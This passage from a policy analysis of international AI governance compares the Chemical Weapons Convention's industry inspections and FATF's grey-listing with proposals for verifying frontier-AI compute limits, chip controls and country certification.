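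But Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can question the actor and pass judgement. The signatories of the Paris Call did not create one or agree to meet again to review progress. The governments that signed are also poorly placed to judge the companies. None of them is the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and Canada had recently announced an investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere, another signatory, which gives it a financial reason to be lenient with that company.

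Signing doesn't give companies any of a state's legal powers, but appearing as partners in a joint effort helps them politically, because governments find it harder to regulate a partner strictly than an ordinary business. The declaration's language encourages this impression of partnership, since "we commit" covers both governments and the companies they regulate.

Companies can help make international rules without this problem. At the International Labour Organization, employers have voted on labour conventions since 1919. Workers' representatives, whose interests are opposed to the employers', also vote, and governments then decide whether to ratify the conventions and apply them to companies through their own law. In Paris, the four civil society groups endorsed the text but gained no right to question the companies, and the people who might suffer from a large-scale accident had no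 representatives of their own.

The companies' presence would be easier to defend if the governments had asked for more in return. The governments could have named an official in each country to receive incident reports, set a date for the repository to open, and required each company to publish a yearly account of what it had done. The six governments could still do all of this without a new treaty, and a company that refused to comply would have to explain why it had signed.

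## Inspection under treaty: how the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and has 193 members. Only states can join, but inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, have made thousands of visits to factories, many of them privately owned. The signatories of the Paris Call, by contrast, gave nobody the right to visit a company and check whether it keeps its promises.

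The OPCW has no such power over AI companies. It cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its safety tests for outside review, even tests of whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent, as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before and must now do so for AI.

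### From the treaty to the factory

Many chemicals that could become weapons also have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks, but it is one chemical step from mustard gas. They also use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. The Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, and uses lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide which plants to watch. According to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a chemical's schedule depended on its toxicity, history in warfare and commercial usefulness. The Convention also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

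| Group | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams in a research or medical laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (less for some chemicals) | 10 tonnes (less for some chemicals) |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

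The treaty reaches companies through national law. Each member state must make the banned activities crimes for everyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. It must also name a national authority, usually an office in a ministry, to deal with the OPCW. Its law then requires companies to keep records, report to the authority and let inspectors in. Australia's law (Australian Government, 2014) has separate rules for visits by Australian officials and by international inspectors. Britain's law also makes companies supply information and admit the OPCW, and the British authority deals with about 350 organisations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

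Companies report their figures every year, and the national authority has 90 days after the year ends to pass them to the OPCW. It must also declare the coming year's plans for scheduled chemicals. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) also requires national totals for production, use and trade, with imports and exports broken down by country. The OPCW can therefore compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. It also tracks which members have filed, as in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

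The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect. Under the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, it selects Schedule 3 plants at random. It gives at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection and five days' notice of a Schedule 3 inspection. Inspectors tour the plant, read its records and sometimes take samples to check that its activities match the declaration and that it is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals.

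A company that turns inspectors away breaks its country's law, and its government must prosecute it. The OPCW cannot fine the company. If the government does nothing, the other members can restrict the country's rights under the treaty or, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations.

Inspectors might learn a company's trade secrets, so an annex to the treaty limits them to the information they need and requires the OPCW to keep it confidential. Officials from the host country also accompany the inspectors, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs these escorts to protect the plant's confidential information.

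### Why chemical companies agreed

Chemical trade associations advised the negotiators in Geneva during the 1980s. The industry had a reputation to repair, because Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for poison gas and a German company had helped Libya build a weapons plant. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from around the world publicly supported a ban.

Governments also tried out inspections before agreeing to them. From 1988, many held trials on their own territory, often at working commercial plants, and reported the results to the negotiators. The trials showed which records inspectors needed and where a visit might expose secrets. Companies could then argue for specific safeguards instead of opposing inspection altogether. In its guide for inspected firms, the UK government (2016) describes "intensive consultations" with British industry before the treaty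 took effect.

The American chemical industry could also have lost sales if the United States had stayed outside the treaty. Members had agreed to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years, and the industry's main trade association estimated the possible loss at about $600 million a year. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

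AI companies have similar reasons to want common rules, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for treaties on AI safety. But chemical companies gave up almost nothing they sold under the Convention, since nerve agents had no commercial market. A treaty limiting AI training would restrict frontier developers' main business, so their support for a treaty in principle is weak evidence that they would accept a strict one.

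### The inspection record

Diplomat Magazine published the OPCW's announcement of its 3,000th industry inspection, and the total has since passed 4,000. Inspectors have mostly found mistakes in declarations, such as wrong quantities or plants that did not need to be declared. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme.

This record may show that inspections deter cheating, or that few companies wanted to cheat. The inspections are also infrequent. The OPCW planned 200 for 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic, while nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years, though the OPCW inspects plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals more often.

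Governments committed the worst known violations. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but over 11 years OPCW staff found "numerous gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" in the declaration, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). After the Assad government fell, inspectors visited undeclared sites and interviewed former officials.

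The Convention provides challenge inspections for sites that a state has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, although the OPCW still trains staff for them. A government that demands an inspection looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may retaliate with a demand of its own. The accused can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, which gives it time to hide evidence. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the poison.

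### Proposals for an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that AI much more intelligent than humans could kill everyone. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent.

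The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer that wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would first have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The maximum for further training of existing models would be 10²³. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Companies could still own their data centres. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, protect whistleblowers and, as a last resort, allow military attacks on illegal AI projects.

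| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Chemicals and plants | Chips, data centres and training runs |
| How often | Yearly | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days for chips; before each monitored training run |
| Ordinary checks | Occasional visits with notice | Continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site at first |
| Challenge inspections | Go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects | Need the agreement of every council member |
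| Access to a challenged site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |

The voting rule for challenge inspections is a serious weakness in MIRI's draft. The United States and China would be the first members of its council, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both could still use satellites, spies and whistleblowers to look for secret data centres, but neither could insist on going inside one. Other countries would have to admit inspectors without a vote.

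Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

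Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government expects from a race. If leaders think the winner would gain lasting dominance, each government has a reason to race whatever the other does. If they think an uncontrolled race could end in disaster even for the winner, each should prefer restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Inspections help most in the second case, because they reduce the fear that the other side will cheat. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) finds that both governments recognise the risks but worry that restraint would help the other side. Martin and Kelly's conclusion could therefore be right and still not persuade either government.

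Other proposals would permit more development than MIRI's. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits of models, security and company management above a compute threshold, and a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development.

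Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a plan to control chip factories instead. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. This looks enforceable because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But chips already made could still train models until governments removed them.

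### From chips to training runs

A rule on facilities limits how many chips someone can have in one place, while a rule on training runs limits how many operations go into one model. The two are linked by time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. For 100,000 chips, the total is:

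100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

A site with 100,000 H100s could therefore reach Belfield's reporting threshold in about a month, and one with 10,000 in about ten months. If all its chips worked on the same model, Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, could reach the threshold in less than three days and would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about 40 minutes.

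The rules on facilities and training runs work better together. Without the rule on facilities, inspectors would have to find out what every cluster was doing. The rule on training runs is also needed because a patient developer could otherwise train a large model on a cluster too small to be declared. Such a cluster could not break the training limit quickly. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips.

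The United States briefly had both kinds of rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Better algorithms weaken both rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take far fewer in later years.

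| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. So in about four years, a developer might be able to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, using a site that inspectors could miss. This could happen sooner, because progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

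To keep up, regulators would have to cut both limits by two-thirds every year. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would let an international agency lower its limit as algorithms improved. But at that rate MIRI's 16-chip limit would fall below a single chip within three years, and inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a chip, so MIRI also wants to restrict research. Those restrictions would be the hardest part of its treaty to check, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

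### What inspectors can count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that many proposals rely on compute because large data centres are hard to hide, governments can restrict physical chips more easily than data or algorithms, and inspectors can measure computing power. A hundred thousand chips may well be easier to find than a small chemical plant.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A chemical inspector can take a sample and identify it, but a data centre training an illegal model may look much like one answering customers' questions. MIRI's draft suggests rerunning some declared work to see whether the results match, or limiting the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does. These methods are promising for large training runs but would be less useful for detecting dangerous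 uses of an existing model. A developer can also copy a trained model far more easily than anyone can replace a destroyed stock of nerve agent.

Company records could fill part of the gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the computing time and purpose of every job. In their example, a company slows down by cutting the share of computing time it spends on making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They acknowledge that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors would still have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label them as something else.

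Chemical thresholds do not age in the same way, since 200 tonnes of phosgene are as dangerous now as in 1997. But the treaty's lists of chemicals can still fall behind. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and one of them exposed the programme in the early 1990s. Members added these agents to Schedule 1 only after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the treaty text published by the OPCW. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the ban also covers unlisted poisons.

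An AI treaty would need a similarly broad ban, with thresholds used mainly to decide where to inspect. MIRI's draft prohibits any AI capable of destroying humanity, however little computing it needs. It also lets the head of its technical body make immediate changes to the thresholds that last 30 days, which is much faster than the chemical treaty allows. However, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer could break the broad ban unintentionally.

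### Military and commercial secrets

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up an entire class of weapons, so their armed forces had less reason to keep inspectors out. No major power is offering to give up military AI, and the same chips can serve customers, analyse intelligence or train a banned model. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit this might seem unfair. The arrangement would also tempt governments to put banned projects at those sites.

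Commercial secrets would also be harder to protect in an AI inspection. The host of a chemical challenge inspection can cover equipment, remove papers and log off its computers before inspectors enter, but inspectors in a data centre need to examine the computers. A stolen chemical recipe is useful only to someone with a factory, while a stolen AI model works on any suitable machines. American developers already struggle to protect their models from foreign spies.

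Ideally, inspectors would have devices that show whether chips are training a model without revealing the data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspection would rely mainly on people inside the data centres, which governments and companies would find hardest to accept.

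### Would the United States and China admit inspectors?

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspections during the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived in Utah and watched the gates of a private company's rocket factory, while American inspectors watched a missile factory in Russia. Both teams could examine some vehicles leaving the factories but could not enter the factories themselves.

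Agreement had been much harder to reach in the 1960s. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, the two sides were divided over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept only three. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

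The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the chemical treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for AI. If China demanded the same protections, each government could block the inspections that mattered most to the other.

Neither government seems close to accepting such a treaty. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his government rejects centralised international control. Trump and President Xi Jinping later agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which is useful but does not let either side check the other. Robert Trager, a specialist in AI governance at Oxford,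 wrote in Foreign Affairs on 3 December that a binding treaty on the pace of AI currently had little hope. He proposes an international standards body as a more realistic first step. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

Governments could build the national part of the system without waiting for a treaty. A legislature could require companies to declare large data centres and training runs to a national authority, and let that authority inspect them. American chemical companies already send similar declarations to the Commerce Department. An American AI register would not reassure China, which would have to take American officials' word that it was accurate. But it would make American companies answer to a public authority with legal powers, and it would give international inspectors declarations to check under any later treaty.

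## Market access as enforcement: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the world's standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate income. Banks almost everywhere check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments under national laws that follow these standards, even though FATF has no treaty behind it and cannot fine a bank. Governments pass those laws partly because foreign banks and investors may pull back from a country that FATF publicly criticises. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar pressure for AI. Countries that regulated their developers properly could trade freely in chips and AI products, and other countries would lose access to them.

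### How the rules reach a bank

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* describes how FATF's work expanded to terrorist financing in 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Among its 40 recommendations, FATF calls on governments to make banks verify who their customers are and to find out who really owns companies.

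Each government writes the recommendations into its own law, so a bank answers to national regulators, much as a chemical plant does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that TD Bank, a Canadian bank, paid American authorities about $3.1 billion in penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it promptly. Penalties this large may lead a bank to turn away customers from a whole country if their business earns less than one mistake could cost.

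### Reviews and lists

FATF's members review one another. For the latest review of Canada, officials from six members and a regional body spent three weeks there in November 2025 and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that reviewers separately assess whether a country has the necessary laws and powers (technical compliance) and how well these work in practice (effectiveness). They rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 desired outcomes. They rated Canada's substantial on six and moderate on five.

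A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve, according to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and can put the country on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make banks check business with Myanmar more closely.

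FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024. The country strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on who owns companies and prosecuted more launderers, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Assessors then visited to check the reforms, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had listed 22 jurisdictions in June, so 18 remain. FATF has told one of them, Vietnam, to make tangible progress by February 2027.

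Grey-listing does not itself require banks to do anything. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks need not apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a listed country, though they must consider a country's rules when they handle accounts for its banks. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) adds that the EU and Britain use the lists for their own purposes, which makes it harder for banks to tell when extra checks are necessary. A cautious bank may apply them anyway or stop dealing with a listed country's banks, a practice known as de-risking. Local banks then find it harder to move money across borders, which gives them a strong reason to press their government for reform.

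### What a listing costs

Countries with weak controls on money laundering often have other problems that deter investors, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would exaggerate the effect of listing. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from those other problems in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

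Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables, including versions of American interest rates and countries' credit ratings. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, to select those that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding all the selected variables constant.

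"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows", an IMF working paper, found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The paper compares each quarter's inflows with that quarter's GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

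That estimate is fragile. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a listing, and the result ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent depending on how many quarters around the announcement Kida and Paetzold included. Investors may also have been reacting to the bad news that led to the listing. Some earlier studies found little or no effect, though one based on cross-border payment records found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

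Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate a smaller but still substantial fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same hypothetical country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from anything banks had done during the preceding review, so their estimate is the better guide to the effect of the list itself. They also found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country left the list.

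### Has money laundering declined?

FATF reports widespread reform. By its count, 85 of the 112 jurisdictions it had publicly identified by October 2024 had since made the necessary reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence service, SAMIFIN. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

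These figures measure laws and procedures, not crime. Launderers hide what they do, so estimates of the total are too rough to show a trend. Moody's *When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes to the UK* reports a 2025 estimate by the National Crime Agency that criminals launder more than £100 billion a year through or within Britain, which helped to found FATF. Without a comparable figure from the 1980s, nobody can tell whether that is an improvement. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in laundering are hard to assess, and Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results do not show that listing reduces it. There is good evidence that FATF changes laws and fairly good evidence that its lists move capital, but very little evidence that it has reduced money laundering.

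### Reviewing the United States

FATF published its latest review of the United States on 1 December 2026. It rated the country high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations. But it also found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency and in the regulation of businesses outside finance (Jarvis 2026, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*).

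In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the government who owned them. In response, FATF raised the United States' rating for company ownership from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). A year later the Treasury exempted American companies. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that this released more than 99 per cent of the entities previously required to report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026). The Treasury rejected the auditor's recommendation to look for ways to reduce the resulting risks.

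FATF criticised the exemption, gave the United States three years to correct its main failings and placed it under "enhanced follow-up", which is milder than the grey list. This was not obviously favouritism. In FATF's previous round of reviews, a country could face a listing review if it was rated low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, including at least two lows, and the United States fell below substantial on only two. But the number of weak ratings does not measure how much harm each weakness does abroad, and anonymous American companies can hide money that comes from any country.

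FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. Before FATF's review of the United States, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether FATF would ever list the country. Listing it would probably achieve little, because banks elsewhere can't easily do without dollars.

### Certifying countries for AI

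Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify countries that enforced them. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to obey the rules.

They also drew on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise air safety, and the United States can ban a country's airlines from American airports if their government's supervision falls short.

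Under the AI proposal, members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips to that country. In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt both bans to be certified itself. Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certification.

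Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. If Canada were certified, one developer could be based there and another, equally careful, in a country that isn't certified.

| | Developer in Canada | Developer in the uncertified country |
|---|---|---|
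| Buying advanced chips | Members can sell to it, subject to other export rules | Members refuse |
| Training a large model | Needs a Canadian licence and a licensed data centre | Follows local law, if there is any |
| Selling to members | Allowed | Banned, along with other companies' goods made using its AI |
| Hiding a dangerous training run | Canada must punish it | Its own government may do nothing |

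The Canadian developer would deal only with Canadian officials. Before training a model, it would tell them about its data, methods and hardware, and either it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. If Canada repeatedly let developers break the rules, it could lose its certificate. Canadian companies that followed the rules would then lose chips and customers too, so they would have a commercial reason to want a competent regulator.

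The other developer could not earn a certificate through its own good conduct. It could lobby its government, move to a certified country, or make do with its existing chips and with customers in other uncertified countries. This would be unfair to a careful company, but it would give the company a reason to demand regulation at home. If its government could not afford a regulator, the international organisation could monitor the company, but the government would still have to punish violations.

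The chip ban would be much easier to enforce than the import ban. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from a banned model, and anyone can download an open model without going through customs. FATF can rely on banks to examine payments, but nobody has a similar record of every use of AI. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

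They argue that international trade law would allow the restrictions, because it has exceptions for safety and national security. A government might still have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. That would be easier to show for a ban on the most advanced chips than for a ban on every product AI had helped design.

### Who writes the rules, and who pays?

FATF's members decide its standards. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, counted 39 members (37 countries and territories and two regional organisations), while FATF (2026) puts its wider network at more than 200 jurisdictions. Regional bodies represent non-members at meetings, but most countries that have to follow the rules have no vote of their own.

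Trager and colleagues would give places on the AI organisation's board to civil society and to countries without frontier developers. They also suggest reserving some for the countries with the most advanced AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Powerful countries might not join otherwise. But this would give the governments with the most to gain from weak rules a large say in writing them.

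FATF's system has also hurt poorer countries more. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF eventually responded, more than 20 years after it published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000. FATF (2024) announced that it would prioritize reviewing its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors, and expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the next cycle. In October 2026 it also agreed to tailor its assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

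An AI organisation could avoid some of this harm from the start. Most poor countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so members could let hospitals and universities there keep buying small numbers of chips without a certificate. The offer of monitoring would help countries that want larger data centres but lack specialists to supervise them.

A harder problem is that countries can comply on paper without achieving results. FATF's president said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Rich countries can also do this, as the American ownership law showed. Trager and colleagues would therefore have the AI organisation judge results as well as laws, as FATF now does. FATF's reviewers can examine convictions and seized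 assets, but a country that has had no serious AI accident may be well regulated or merely lucky. Reviewers would therefore have to test the regulator itself, for example by checking whether it had found violations that companies had not reported.

### Could it work without the United States?

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would regulate their own developers and then want the same rules elsewhere. They warned that the strictest version of their scheme might unravel if a few key markets left. The United States now opposes common international rules and has no licensing law for frontier models, so it would probably not qualify for certification. Certified countries would then have to refuse most of the world's best models, which would hurt them more than it hurt American developers.

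Trager and colleagues reply that a smaller group could begin and admit others later. That is more realistic in one respect now that the 21 countries behind the Call for Control of September 2026 are interested in such a body. The group could start by publishing reviews and add trade penalties once it had enough members. FATF also set standards for about a decade before it listed anyone, but it had the United States, and therefore the dollar, from the beginning. An AI group's nearest substitute for the dollar is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Few European governments would risk the retaliation that using ASML against the United States would invite.

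Since 2023, the EU, California and New York have all legislated on frontier AI, so an international organisation would have some regulators to assess. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such laws often exempt defence and national security. The certification plan also excludes military AI, on the grounds that civilian rules are more urgent and easier to agree. Certified countries could therefore still build dangerous systems for their armed forces. The proposed licensing threshold is also outdated, since Colossus 2 could reach it in well under an hour.

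The United States has shown that it can ration chips by country. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights also sorted countries into three groups and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The groups were based mainly on countries' relations with Washington, not on how well they regulated AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but it kept other controls on sales to China.

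Those controls weaken the threat of a chip ban against China, the country besides the United States whose membership would matter most. American law already denies Chinese companies the best chips, so China would lose little more by staying uncertified. A promise to restore access might persuade China to join, but Washington would have to agree to sell its main rival the chips it has spent years withholding.
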